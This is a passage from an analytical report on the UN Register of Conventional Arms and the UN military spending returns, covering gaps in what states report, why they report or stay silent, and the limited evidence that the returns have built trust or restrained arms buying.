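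### Entries without types or numbers

Some returns also list a transfer but give little information about it. Reporting is weakest for missiles. In their returns for 2017, China entered its missile exports to Pakistan as "Not declared", and Sweden named the system it had traded but gave the number as "Classified". Australia also withheld the number of items in this category that it had received from the United States, but the American return listed four.

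Wezeman suggests that governments treat missiles differently because they are ammunition. A count of launchers or aircraft shows what a state could use in a war, but a count of missiles also shows how long it could keep firing. If he is right, the gaps will be hard to close, because governments are most reluctant to disclose the information their neighbours most want.

Leaving out the type of weapon can matter as much as leaving out how many were transferred. France reported missile exports to India and Qatar for 2020 without specifying the type. According to Wezeman and Wezeman, other sources indicate that the deliveries included both short-range missiles for air combat and cruise missiles that can hit ground targets about 300 kilometres away. Both belong to the same category, but they have very different implications for the buyer's neighbours. Reports also seldom show whether weapons are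 new or second-hand.

The Register does not cover some important equipment, including advanced air and missile defence systems, tanker aircraft, transport aircraft and radars. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have bought such defence systems from the United States, which greatly strengthens them against Iran, their main rival. Even perfect returns would have left these purchases out, but readers could learn of them because the US government publishes its own detailed reports.

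### What producers can keep to themselves

Few states fill in the optional part of the Register, on holdings and domestic purchases. Counts by Wezeman and colleagues for 2018 and Wezeman and Wezeman for 2022 show how far this reporting has declined:

| Content of the return | 2018 data | 2022 data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All returns | 43 | 70 |
| Includes holdings | 18 (42 per cent) | 12 (17 per cent) |
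| Includes purchases from domestic industry | 9 (21 per cent) | 4 (6 per cent) |

Some of these returns give little information. Six of the 18 states that reported holdings for 2018 gave numbers without describing the weapons. The United States reported buying eight warships from its own industry in 2017 but gave no other details about them. American government sources show that they ranged from a lightly armed patrol vessel of 260 tonnes to an aircraft carrier of 100,000 tonnes.

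A state that imports its weapons has much less control than one that makes them over what others learn about them, because exporters can report the sales. If a state has no arms industry, its imports are close to a complete list of the major weapons its forces acquire. For 2017, exporters named 86 states as buyers, 53 of which had not filed returns themselves.

Many states both import and produce weapons, and they too can disclose less as they assemble or produce more of them at home. India acquired about 252 Su-30MKI combat aircraft from Russia between 2002 and 2018, which became the backbone of its air force, but it reported importing only 72. Russia reported exporting 52. The rest are probably missing because India assembled or partly produced most of the aircraft itself. Wezeman and colleagues describe a similar change in Pakistan, where suppliers' returns became less informative as the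 country moved from buying complete weapons to producing them under licence.

Some governments regard this imbalance as discriminatory. The 2019 expert group discussed giving domestic purchases a higher status in the Register but could not agree on a recommendation. When Wezeman and colleagues reviewed 14 militarily important states in 2020, China, India and Russia had never reported their holdings or domestic purchases. Only Germany and Japan had regularly filed detailed returns on transfers, holdings, domestic purchases and military spending, though Japan withheld its data on missiles.

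### Spending returns and outside estimates

Spending returns have no mirror data, so readers have to compare them with outside estimates, such as SIPRI's. SIPRI tries to apply one definition of military spending to every country. The definition includes the armed forces, the defence ministry, military research, soldiers' pensions, military aid to other countries, and paramilitary forces trained and equipped for military operations. It excludes civil defence and veterans' benefits. A government that pays soldiers' pensions from its welfare budget can therefore report its defence budget honestly and still give a lower figure than SIPRI does.

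China provides the most detailed comparison. Its UN return for 2017 divided spending into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. A Chinese defence white paper gave similar information, with a total of 1,043 billion yuan. Tian and Su (2021), in *A New Estimate of China’s Military Expenditure*, put spending that year at 1,424 billion yuan, about 1.36 times the official figure. They break the gap down for 2019:

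| Item, 2019 | Billion yuan |
| --- | --- |
| Official defence budget | 1,213 |
| Military research outside the budget | 172.6 |
| Payments to demobilised and retired soldiers | 139.9 |
| People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force | 123.6 |
| Military share of the coast guard | 11.1 |
| Arms imports and construction outside the budget | 0.6 |
| SIPRI estimate (rounded) | 1,660 |

Much of this gap comes from differing definitions of military spending. China, for example, lists spending on the armed police under public safety rather than defence, and anyone who can read Chinese budget documents can look it up.

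Military research is the largest item and the most doubtful. China stated in 2010 that its defence budget already included military research. Tian and Su think that there is more outside the budget, but they have no official figure, so they estimate it. They subtract the money for civilian agencies that publish their spending from the central government's science and technology budget. They assume that the rest goes to agencies with a military or security role and that 90 per cent of it is for military purposes. They then project the result to other years using the growth of the whole science budget. If China's statement is correct, the gap for 2019 shrinks from 448 billion yuan to about 275 billion.

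SIPRI's own estimate of China's military spending has also changed considerably. Its earlier method gave 1,803 billion yuan for 2019, 590 billion above the official budget. The new method reduced that gap by about a quarter, although China had not changed its figures. The estimate for extra military construction alone fell from 69.4 billion yuan to 0.1 billion.

Other institutions also disagree with SIPRI. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compares China's official budget of $220 billion for 2023 with several recent estimates. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, gave about $235 billion for 2024, SIPRI about $318 billion, and the Pentagon between $330 billion and $450 billion. China's official figure is nearly complete by the lowest estimate but covers only about half of its spending by the highest. Outside estimates can therefore show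 that a return probably leaves something out, but not how much.

Official figures can also be higher than independent estimates. NATO's figure for Canada's military spending in 2025 was $5.0 billion higher than SIPRI's (2026) estimate of $37.5 billion, and NATO did not publish what the extra money covered. SIPRI warns that the alliance's new spending targets give members a reason to relabel civilian projects, and mentions a reported Italian attempt to count a bridge to Sicily as military-related. The UN accepts reports that governments have prepared for other organisations, so two states with similar forces could file quite different totals without breaking any rules.

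For Russia, the main difficulty is finding out what the money is spent on. The classified share of its national defence budget grew from an estimated 73 per cent in 2024 to about 79 per cent in 2025, according to SIPRI. Even if Russia resumed filing reports and gave an accurate total, outsiders could check very little of the breakdown.

The $7.4 billion that SIPRI's database lists for Iran's military spending in 2025 is probably too low, because Iran pays for some of its missiles and drones with oil revenue that never enters the military budget. In SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026), the researcher Zubaida Karim says that the official figures "almost certainly understate" what Iran spends.

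SIPRI does not attempt work like its study of China for most countries. It accepts national figures unless it has convincing evidence against them, and UN returns are among its sources. When a return agrees with SIPRI's database, it is probably because both draw on the same government budget. Comparing the two can catch copying errors, but it does not test whether the budget was complete.

Spending returns also vary greatly in detail. Of the 30 returns for 2018, 15 used the standardized form, 11 used the simplified form, three gave a single total and one was a nil report. No state filled in every field of the standardized form. Yet Wezeman and colleagues report that 138 governments had published spending figures for 2019 with some breakdown. SIPRI (2022) used documents containing such figures to prepare an example return for most countries.

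### What the returns still add

Despite their gaps, Register returns regularly disclose sales that were not public, or give numbers for sales previously known only in outline. France's return for 2017 listed exports of more than 600 armoured combat vehicles to nine countries. Researchers already knew about many of the contracts but not how many vehicles France had delivered. In their returns for 2020, Belarus disclosed that it had exported 40 tanks to Uganda, and Türkiye gave new details of how many armoured vehicles it had sold to several countries.

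The returns are an especially useful source on governments that publish little else. China does not produce a national report on its arms exports, and Russia publishes only the total value of its exports. Wezeman notes that a substantial part of the information in their returns over the years was new or more precise than that in other sources.

Most of the information in the Register is available elsewhere. Wezeman thinks the Register matters mainly because each return is an official communication from a government. A ministry can dismiss or ignore a press report about tanks, but it can't so easily disown a number it sent to the UN. Neighbouring governments can cite that number to the ministry and ask about the next one.

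Spending returns add less new information, because the governments that file them have usually published the same totals at home, often in more detail. Their main advantage is that they put many countries' figures in one place and partly in a common form. But states report in their own currencies and at current prices, so readers have to convert the figures and adjust them for inflation before comparing countries or years. The online archive also did not work for the first half of 2020.

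## Why states report or stay silent

Most governments that don't report to the Register appear not to because no one in government treats reporting as important. A smaller group, including several of the world's largest arms buyers, has political objections or something to protect. Governments seldom explain why they did not report, so researchers have to infer the reasons from what those governments report elsewhere, when they stopped reporting, and what their diplomats tell the UN.

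### Democracy and support for transparency

Few statistical studies examine why states report. James Lebovic studied the link between democracy and reporting in the *Journal of Peace Research* in 2006, using returns to the Register for 1992–2001. His data end in the year with the highest participation, so they cannot explain why so many governments later stopped reporting.

More recently, Tobias Risse examined whether more democratic states give more support to arms control. Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control* calls his work the first global quantitative study of that relationship. Risse found that democracies were more supportive of measures on conventional weapons, regardless of who had designed the measures. They were more supportive of measures on nuclear weapons only when other democracies had started the initiative. Risse argues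 that democratic institutions and norms encourage cooperation on conventional arms but make governments selective about whom they trust on nuclear ones.

However, states find it easier to vote for transparency than to report. In December 2025, 150 states voted for resolution 80/28, which continued the Register, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will. Only 75 states filed a return that year, so at least half of the resolution's supporters did not file the return it asks for.

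Individual cases also fit the democratic explanation badly. By March 2019, nine of the ten largest arms exporters had reported for 2017, including China and Russia, and Wezeman found that the exception was Israel. Several large democracies missed the spending report for 2021. Regional differences are larger. For 2017, 36 of Europe's 47 states filed a Register return, compared with one of Africa's 54. But Europe has many democracies, well-staffed ministries and several other bodies asking for the same data, and comparing regions cannot separate these influences.

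Officials and researchers have offered other explanations, and each predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see if it were the main cause |
| --- | --- |
| Lack of staff and data | States that compile the data for another body also report to the Register |
| Too many overlapping reports | Participation falls when a new reporting duty begins |
| Fear of revealing weakness | Silent states also keep the information out of other public reports |
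| Categories that miss local concerns | Participation rises when the categories change |
| No visible benefit | States report when someone prompts them and lapse when attention fades |
| Political protest | Objectors stay away together and return when the grievance ends |

### Staff and data

Many states have limited capacity to collect data on arms transfers, and some have no procedure for it, according to *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), an article from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Two advisers to that year's expert group wrote it. An exporting government usually finds collection easier, because it has to license each sale and so keeps a list. A government that only imports may have to gather the figures from its army, navy, air force and police.

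Rich governments have staffing problems too, as the late American return for 2021 showed. In Oceania, five states reported for 2015, none for 2016 and one for 2017. Even Australia and New Zealand, which have the means to report, did not do so for 2016. This irregular record looks more like missed deadlines than a change of policy.

But a lack of data cannot explain why 18 UN members reported their 2017 transfers under the Arms Trade Treaty and sent nothing to the Register. They had already compiled nearly all the data needed for the Register, and at least 14 of them had put it on a public website. The treaty lets a government restrict its report to the other parties, but only four of the 54 states that had reported for 2017 had done so.

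Since 1997, members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body with members in Europe, Central Asia and North America, have shared their Register returns with each other. According to Wezeman's figures for 2017, seven governments reported to the OSCE but not to the UN, and nine did the reverse. It is hard to think of a security reason for reporting to only one body. More likely, different officials handle the two requests, or someone forgot one of them.

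Lack of capacity is also a poor explanation for the long decline. A total of 124 governments filed reports for 2001, and most states' administrations have not weakened enough since then to explain the drop. A state with no transfers needs hardly any data to file a nil report.

Helping states report costs money, and not every supporter of the Register wants to spend it. The latest expert group recommended translating the online database and UNODA's handbook into all six official UN languages, to help officials who don't work in any of the languages now available. The Secretariat estimated that the translations, the next expert group and the resolution's other requests would cost about $870,000 over 2027 and 2028. The United States voted for the resolution but said that "no augmented resources should be devoted to this effort", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First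 Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025).

### Overlapping reports

A European government that belongs to the Arms Trade Treaty receives at least three requests for similar information: for the Register, the treaty's annual report and the OSCE exchange (Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar, 2020, *Reporting on Conventional Arms Transfers and Transfer Control*). UNIDIR also lists the reports that European Union members must send to the EU, that parties to an inter-American convention must send to the Organization of American States, and that many governments give their parliaments. An official who has already completed several of these may see little point in reporting to the Register, which is not legally required.

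This explanation fits the recent record well. The number of Register returns rose once UNODA could reuse treaty reports. In 2017, 18 treaty parties submitted the report the treaty required but not the voluntary one to the Register.

Reporting under the Arms Trade Treaty does not explain how the decline began, because the first treaty reports, covering 2015, were not due until May 2016. Wezeman counted 124 returns to the Register for 2001 and 56 for 2014, even with several years of late arrivals included. The lowest total was 39, for 2020, so about four-fifths of the fall (68 of 85 returns) came before any treaty report was due. The OSCE exchange does not explain the decline either, since it began in 1997 and participation in the Register rose for several years afterwards.

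### Fear of revealing weakness

A government may worry that its report will show a rival how few tanks it has bought or how soon it would run out of missiles. Reporting has been low in Africa and the Middle East since the Register began, and Wezeman notes that both regions have many conflicts and high tension between states. In Africa, though, weak administration could also explain the low reporting.

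Saudi Arabia and Qatar are a clearer test because they can afford the staff to prepare reports. Their silence is consistent with a concern for security, but exporters' reports limit what it conceals. Of the 306 lines in exporters' returns for 2017, 153 named a buyer that had not reported. A silent buyer avoids only confirming its suppliers' figures and disclosing whatever they leave out.

Obvious danger alone does not stop states from reporting. Israel, Kuwait and Ukraine had all filed returns for 2024 by October 2025, and Ukraine was at war.

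The best direct evidence that security concerns limit reporting comes from governments that take part. The United Kingdom and Japan are among the most open states in the world about their forces, yet both cited national security when they left the size of their 2017 missile stocks out of their returns. Because the form allows such omissions, a government worried about disclosing one kind of weapon can still file a return. Security concerns therefore explain gaps in returns, especially on missiles and holdings, better than they explain missing returns.

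### Categories and benefits

The Register's main categories suit regions where governments worry about tanks and aircraft crossing a border, but in West Africa and much of Latin America, rifles and pistols are the more pressing danger. Ecuador told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025 that arms trafficking had become one of the main sources of power for the country's criminal groups, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025).

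The UN has invited states to report small arms since 2006 and has given these weapons more prominence on the form since 2016, but participation fell from 2007 onwards, and only one African state reported for 2017. If governments had been staying away because the form had no place for small arms, these changes should have brought some of them in. In the Americas, the number of returns tripled in 2023, after UNODA's campaign, although the list of weapons had barely changed, so the categories were probably not the main obstacle there.

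Changing the list further would not address Ecuador's concern, because the Register records transfers between governments and Ecuador's problem is weapons that reach gangs. A government in that position could report every year and still learn almost nothing about the weapons it fears most.

A more general explanation is that officials see no benefit from reporting. Filing takes time and may draw awkward questions, and a government that does not file can still read everyone else's returns. *The Future of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (Wezeman, 2003) listed a failure to provide useful data among the Register's problems, but participation was then close to its peak, with well over 100 governments filing.

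Despite those doubts, governments may have paid more attention to the Register in the 1990s, when it was a new response to a recent war, than they did later, when it was one of many annual requests. The increase in returns after UNODA's campaign supports this reading, because the campaign did not make the data more useful or give states a new legal duty.

Filing late is very weak evidence of a government's attitude to transparency. By mid-March 2019, eight states had filed their reports for 2017 too late for the UN's annual compilation. They included China, France and India, but also the Netherlands, which sponsors the General Assembly's resolutions on the Register.

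The same kind of reminder may not work everywhere. UNIDIR argues that help should address each state's specific difficulties, and asks whether technical measures alone can increase public reporting. A small ministry may need training, while a government that has decided for political reasons not to report is unlikely to start because the form is simpler.

### China and Taiwan

China stopped filing Register returns in the late 1990s. The usual explanation is that it was protesting American returns that listed arms supplied to Taiwan, which China regards as part of its territory. The Register covers transfers between UN member states, so an entry for Taiwan could imply that Taiwan was a member state.

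China later resumed reporting and filed every year during the 2010s. If the usual explanation is right, China had stopped because it objected to how another government described a recipient, and secrecy about its own trade had little to do with it. This kind of protest can end quickly once the disputed entry is removed. In the meantime, a large exporter that withdraws over one entry stops reporting all of its sales.

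### The Arab states' objection

The most organised objection today comes from the Arab states. Speaking for the Arab Group in November 2025, Morocco said that transparency should not be confined to conventional arms and that states should also exchange information on other weapons, including nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The group asked for a vote on the resolution for this reason, though it declared its support for transparency in general.

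The objection has some logic. Morocco named no country, but Israel, which files Register returns, is widely believed to have nuclear weapons that it does not acknowledge. If every state in the region reported in full, the Register would show most of what the Arab armies had bought but no nuclear weapons, which matter most in the balance between them and Israel.

The Netherlands, which sponsored the resolution, did not answer this point. Its representative stressed that reporting was voluntary, that 175 states had taken part at least once and that the Register's mandate was long established and widely supported. Yet data on tanks can be useful even without nuclear data, because two Arab neighbours without nuclear weapons could still reassure each other about their conventional forces.

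It is also doubtful that the objection explains why so many Arab states fail to report. It does not apply to the spending report, which has no list of weapons that could omit nuclear arms, and Reaching Critical Will records that the Assembly adopted its 2025 resolution on military spending without a vote. If the Register's scope were the obstacle, Arab governments should be readier to report their spending, but few Middle Eastern states do. The objection does not require silence either, since Kuwait abstained on the Register resolution in 2025 but had filed a return for 2024. The objection is probably a sincere diplomatic position, but it does not account for most of the failure to report.

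### Russia's objection

Russia, by contrast, wants the Register to stay narrow. In October 2025 its representative called the Register a key mechanism for transparency and for spotting destabilising build-ups of weapons, but was sceptical of attempts to widen its scope and recalled that others had used it for unrelated purposes, such as setting the terms of arms embargoes. The Security Council's 2006 embargo on North Korea, for example, defined the banned heavy weapons by the Register's seven categories. Adding categories could therefore affect what Russia may sell as well as what it is asked to report.

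One reply is that a Russian official on an expert group can block any change that goes too far. The other is that weapons change, so a fixed list would gradually miss more of what states buy.

Russia has reported in most years despite its objection. It also voted for the 2025 resolution as a whole, although the text adapted the Register's scope.

### Who abstained in 2025

No state voted against resolution 80/28. The United Nations record of the committee vote on 4 November 2025 names those that abstained, both on the whole text and on two paragraphs that states voted on separately:

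| Subject of the vote | For | Abstained | Who abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A preambular paragraph, apparently the one mentioning the Arms Trade Treaty | 120 | 30 | 17 Arab states, Belarus, Bhutan, Cuba, India, Indonesia, Iran, Mozambique, Nicaragua, Russia, Sri Lanka, Türkiye, the United States and Zimbabwe |
| The next review of the Register, including its scope | 129 | 23 | 19 Arab states, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Russia |
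| The resolution as a whole | 149 | 25 | 19 Arab states, Cuba, Equatorial Guinea, Iran, Kenya, Nicaragua and Uganda |

The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 150 votes to none, again with 25 abstentions. The first resolution on the Register, in 1991, also received 150 votes, but only two states abstained.

The 19 Arab states that abstained on the whole text were Algeria, Bahrain, Djibouti, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Libya, Mauritania, Morocco, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Somalia, Sudan, Tunisia, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen. Lebanon and Mauritania voted for the preambular paragraph and abstained on the rest. This suggests that the Arab states abstained more because of the exclusion of weapons of mass destruction than because of the treaty.

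Several other states objected to the treaty. Egypt told the committee that it abstained on the paragraph because the treaty's lack of clear criteria made it open to selective use. India, Indonesia and the United States objected to references to the treaty but voted for the resolution as a whole. Iran and Cuba rejected all such references but gave no specific reason for abstaining on the whole text. Reaching Critical Will lists no explanation from Kenya, Uganda, Equatorial Guinea or Nicaragua.

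Cuba also rejected attempts to link the treaty with instruments that all states accept. The Register's recent recovery depends heavily on such a link, because UNODA reuses treaty reports as Register returns. This may give the treaty's critics another reason to see the Register as a project of other states. There is no sign yet that any state has stopped reporting because of it.

### Silence and secrecy

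A state can stay silent at the UN without being secretive. The United States last filed a military spending return for 2015, but it has continued to publish its defence budget in great detail, so an analyst in Moscow or Beijing loses almost no information when the UN return is missing. The same is true of the treaty parties that published their 2017 transfers on the treaty's website but did not report to the Register.

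A government can also become less open while it continues to report, and a table of which states filed would not show the change. France, Italy, Norway and Sweden once led in publishing data on their arms exports but now publish less, according to a tracking tool that Holtom and colleagues cite.

Diplomats' statements to the UN are not a reliable guide to their governments' reporting records. In autumn 2025, Singapore said it had regularly filed Register returns since 1993, and India said it filed one every year. Neither was on Stohl and Bramlett's list of states whose returns for 2024 had arrived by 5 October. Both may have been late, as India was with its return for 2017.

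Pakistan is the hardest case to explain. It reported for more than two decades before it stopped, so it had the staff and the data. Its rivalry with India existed throughout that period and the main categories changed little, so neither readily explains why it stopped. It is not a party to the Arms Trade Treaty, so a treaty report cannot have replaced its Register report. In November 2025 it voted for the Register resolution and for both disputed paragraphs, so protest is an unlikely reason. It may have decided that it had more to hide as it built more of its own weapons, or the task may have lapsed when an official moved on, and outside observers could not tell which.

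## Whether the reports have built trust or restrained arms buying

Nobody has shown that either instrument has made rival governments trust each other more or buy fewer weapons. The evidence consists of a few cases in which a Register return played some part in diplomacy, and the judgements of diplomats and researchers, many of whom helped to run or review the Register. One government is known to have refused an arms sale partly because the buyer did not report. No government is known to have cancelled or reduced a purchase because of what a return contained. Even claimed examples are hard to find for the spending report.

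More cases may exist, because talks about arms purchases are usually confidential. For the same reason, outsiders cannot check general statements about how useful the returns have been.

### What success would look like

The Register's founders expected better information to prevent arms build-ups based on misjudgement. Onno Kervers, a diplomat who sat on the 1997 expert group, adds in *Enhancing the Value of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (1998) that a government may decide it can meet its needs with fewer weapons once openness has corrected its view of a neighbour. Reporting also signals that a state is prepared to discuss this part of its security policy.

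If this reasoning is right, each of the Register's aims should leave some trace:

| Aim | What would show success | What the record contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | A government revises its view of a rival, or raises a worry with it, because of a return | A few exchanges over particular entries, and general statements that states use returns in talks |
| Restraint | A government cancels, reduces or refuses a deal because of a return | One refused sale, partly because of missing returns |
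| Early warning | A return alerts governments to a build-up in time for them to act | No documented case |

Even a strong link between reporting and good relations would be weak evidence that reporting builds trust, because trust can also lead states to report. Wezeman pointed out in 2003 that many of the states taking part were in Europe, the Pacific or the Caribbean, where the risk of war between states was very small. Many were also in regions that had practised openness about arms before the Register existed. Comparing those regions with the Middle East would make the Register look effective even if it had changed nothing.

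South East Asia offers a rough test, because most of its states reported for years and then stopped. Eight of the region's 11 states filed returns for 2003, but only Singapore did for each year from 2017 to 2020, according to Wezeman, George and Wezeman (2024), *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia*. The paper still describes the region as having limited tensions and few conflicts between its states. If the returns had been important to trust there, one would expect some sign of damage after they stopped. This is weak evidence, since the region's governments also meet regularly through ASEAN and may not have needed the Register to reassure each other.

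### Cases in which a return mattered

The highest-profile case is probably that of Ukraine and Kenya, which Holtom and colleagues describe. In its 2007 return, Ukraine listed deliveries of tanks, artillery and small arms to Kenya. In 2008, pirates seized a ship carrying more weapons on the same route. Journalists and arms specialists then found that at least some of the arms sent to Kenya had gone on to what is now South Sudan. Governments used Ukraine's return in confidential talks, and because the return was public, it also informed a debate about Kenya's conduct.

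The return helped investigators by giving them an official record of earlier deliveries. But the trade drew attention only after a hijacking, and an entry naming Kenya as the buyer could not show where the weapons ended up. The case is better evidence of accountability than of trust, since the investigation gave other governments more reason to be suspicious of Kenya.

When exporters and importers both report a transfer, comparing their reports can help correct mistakes. South Africa reported exporting two Impala combat aircraft to Cameroon in 1997, while Cameroon reported importing six. South Africa found an error in its own return and sent the UN a correction, according to Chalmers and Greene (1999), *The UN Register of Conventional Arms*. This gave Cameroon's neighbours an accurate official figure, though there is no evidence of what they did with it.

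By contrast, a return caused friction in the dispute over Taiwan. China stopped reporting because the American return for 1997 listed deliveries to Taiwan in a footnote, including 60 F-16 combat aircraft and 30 tanks. Chalmers and Greene, two peace researchers at the University of Bradford, accepted that there was a strong case for reporting these weapons, because the Taiwan Strait was one of the most likely places for a war, but they advised suppliers to leave Taiwan out of their returns if that was the only way to keep China in the Register.

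SIPRI makes a more general claim, that governments use Register data in bilateral and regional consultations to avoid misreading each other. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, made a similar claim in his foreword to the UN's 2000 expert report. Chalmers and Greene write that the Register has helped promote security dialogues in East Asia and the Americas. None of them names a meeting at which a return changed anyone's mind. The claims are plausible, since a diplomat preparing for talks would look up the other side's return, but they are not evidence that the talks went better as a result.

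### One refused sale

In 1997 and 1998, the Netherlands tried to persuade other European Union members to take a buyer's reporting record into account when licensing arms exports. In 2001 it refused to let Egypt buy cartridge links, the metal clips that join rounds of ammunition into a belt. According to Wezeman, the Dutch government cited Egypt's failure to report to the Register as a reason. The refusal did not get Egypt to resume reporting.

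The Dutch decision shows that a supplier can penalise a buyer for not reporting. The problem was that Egypt had published nothing, so the case is not evidence that published data lead to restraint. The goods were also minor, and the Register does not cover them.

Most EU members did not welcome the Dutch proposal. In 1998, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their arms export controls, agreed only that its members could treat participation in the Register as one of many factors in judging a buyer. By 2003, no country had made reporting a condition of sale.

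Wezeman thought a joint refusal to sell could put real pressure on some buyers. Saudi Arabia, for example, bought most of its weapons from the United States, Britain and France, and switching to Russian equipment would have meant replacing a large and expensive arsenal. But all three suppliers would have had to take part and accept the economic consequences of a dispute with a major oil producer.

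Global trends do not show whether reporting encourages restraint. Wezeman and Wezeman note that reporting recovered in 2023 while world arms transfers and military spending were rising. Reporting did not stop that rise, but nobody knows how much governments would have bought without it. Rising tension may also have led governments both to buy more weapons and to take more interest in transparency.

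### Why a build-up is hard to see in the returns

A tank delivered in January 2025 did not have to appear in the Register until 31 May 2026, almost 17 months later. Other governments therefore could not use the report to question the deal before delivery, though they could still discuss the next order.

The delay matters less for a slow build-up. Iraq armed itself over about a decade, and annual returns would have shown its imports mounting well before 1990, even if each was a year late. But the governments reading them might not have been alarmed. Wezeman writes that in the 1980s Iraq's suppliers and neighbours saw its weapons as a counterweight to revolutionary Iran, and that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait even paid for some of them. The weapons looked destabilising after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

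This case is awkward for the Register because Iraq's arsenal was the main reason for creating it. Kuwait knew about the weapons it was helping Iraq buy but misjudged how Iraq would use them, and a list of imports could not have corrected that mistake. An agreed numerical limit would also have been hard to set, since the number of tanks Iraq needed against Iran was enough to threaten Kuwait.

Import figures can also suggest a build-up where none is taking place. In the Register's early years, Greece and Türkiye reported the largest transfers of tanks in its history up to 2003. Wezeman compares these with the International Institute for Strategic Studies' estimates of how many tanks each country had:

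| State | Tanks transferred, as reported | Tanks held in 1991 | Tanks held in 1996 | Change in holdings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greece | 897 | 1,879 | 1,735 | Down 144 |
| Türkiye | 966 | 3,783 | 4,280 | Up 497 |

Greece's tank force was shrinking because it was retiring old tanks faster than it acquired new ones, but the reported transfers made the force appear to be expanding rapidly. Türkiye was expanding its force, but by only about half the number of tanks it reported. A neighbour cannot tell replacement from expansion without knowing a state's holdings, and reporting those to the Register is optional.

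Wezeman also rated how much different kinds of information would help with each aim. In his judgement, spotting a build-up requires data on holdings, weapon models, deployment and military doctrine. He considers exporters' and importers' data useful for this but not essential, although they are the core of the Register. For building confidence, he considers importers' data useful and exporters' data unnecessary. These are one researcher's ratings, but the Greek figures support the emphasis on holdings.

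UN officials have also been cautious about early warning. In a message for the Register's tenth anniversary in 2002, which the Acronym Institute published, Annan said the Register could become a significant early-warning mechanism if states made it more effective. UNODA lists early warning among the Register's benefits but does not give an example.

### Why data have not been enough

If a return worries one of the buyer's neighbours, that state has no forum for questions and has to approach the buyer directly, though the buyer may be the government it trusts least. The Secretariat could ask about obvious mistakes, such as a weapon entered in the wrong category, but had no authority to ask why a state wanted the weapon. Wezeman proposed consultations between the buyer, the supplier and any states that felt threatened.

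A more basic difficulty is that some governments reject the idea behind the Register. Kervers reports that experts from several countries in the 1997 group did not accept that transparency increases confidence and security, and feared that disclosing their holdings and domestic purchases would weaken their security. Both views can be right. Accurate figures will reassure a government that overestimates its rival but alarm one that underestimates it, and they may show a government planning an attack where its target is weak.

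The Register is therefore most likely to reduce tension when two governments fear each other more than the facts justify. But reporting is lowest in the regions with the most conflict and mistrust, and Wezeman concluded in 2019 that low participation and poor-quality reports had made the Register less useful for building confidence.

A board that advises the Secretary-General concluded in interim findings, published in the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), that "transparency alone is no longer a sufficient mechanism of accountability". The board still considers transparency indispensable for reducing ambiguity and preventing miscalculation. It found that transparency measures can work particularly well as part of a wider political process, and that states tend to lose interest in measures that stand alone. This is also expert judgement, but it is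 consistent with the shortage of cases in which a return made a difference by itself.

### The value of an official figure

Supporters of the Register reply that official returns give governments a firmer starting point for talks than open sources, which can be wrong, as Wezeman and colleagues argue. By 2003 Wezeman thought this advantage was already shrinking, because many states that reported to the Register also published official data elsewhere. Governments also benefit from it only if they hold such talks.

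A less expected benefit was better record-keeping. Before the Register, even the governments of several large, developed arms exporters did not compile figures on their own annual transfers, according to Chalmers and Greene. The UN's request prompted many governments to set up or improve systems for monitoring arms transfers. This was useful even if no other state read the returns, because a government can hardly restrain its arms exports without knowing what they are. Reporting on military AI could have a similar effect, since a ministry asked to describe its testing rules would first have to find out what they were.

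Chalmers and Greene also credit the Register with giving parliaments and citizens information they could use to hold military and political leaders to account. In some countries, then, the people most interested in a government's report may have been its own citizens.

### How far the norm of reporting spread

The broadest claim for the Register is that it made reporting on arms transfers normal. UNIDIR found that by 2022 all of the 20 largest exporters had published information on their arms exports through the Register or the Arms Trade Treaty, while only a handful of them had published any 30 years earlier. Wezeman was otherwise very critical of the Register, but he thought its achievement in establishing a global norm on a subject most countries still treated as top secret "should not be underestimated".

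The Register's influence on later agreements is clearest in their categories and forms:

| Later practice | Link to the Register | Other likely causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange of arms transfer data in the OSCE, from the late 1990s | Uses the Register's descriptions of weapons | Members already exchanged military information |
| Inter-American convention on arms acquisitions, adopted in 1999 | Covers the Register's seven categories | Regional efforts to build confidence |
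| Arms Trade Treaty, adopted in 2013 | Uses nearly the same categories and a similar form | Demand for binding rules on arms exports |
| National reports on arms exports, from the early 1990s | Appeared at about the same time | Pressure from parliaments and the public |

Holtom and colleagues describe the Register as a point of reference for the first three. SIPRI's *Reporting International Arms Transfers* (2016) also notes that the Inter-American convention uses the Register's seven categories. The people who drafted these agreements evidently chose to keep the Register's definitions. This saved them from negotiating a new list of weapons and let governments reuse data they already had.

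It is harder to show that the Register was necessary for these agreements. The Register borrowed from the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other major weapons, and European states already had a system for exchanging military data before 1991. The League of Nations had published data on arms transfers from 1925 to 1938. The end of the Cold War made governments more willing to share military information, which could have led to the Register and these agreements independently.

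Chalmers and Greene themselves partly credit domestic politics, writing that returns became more detailed as governments grew more comfortable publishing the information and as parliaments and the public came to expect it. The same pressure could explain national export reports, which parliaments have their own reasons to want, so the evidence linking those reports to the Register is mostly their timing.

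Sharing data with other governments seems to have become more widely accepted than publishing it. UNIDIR judged in 2022 that neither the Register nor the Arms Trade Treaty had clearly established public reporting as a norm. Of the 64 treaty parties that had reported for 2021 by October 2022, 20 had kept their reports from the public, compared with two of the 54 that reported in the treaty's first year.

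It therefore seems fair to credit the Register with providing a common format and making international reporting easier to adopt, but not with all of the growth in openness since 1991. That growth also does not show that governments trust each other more.

### What a reader can infer from a return

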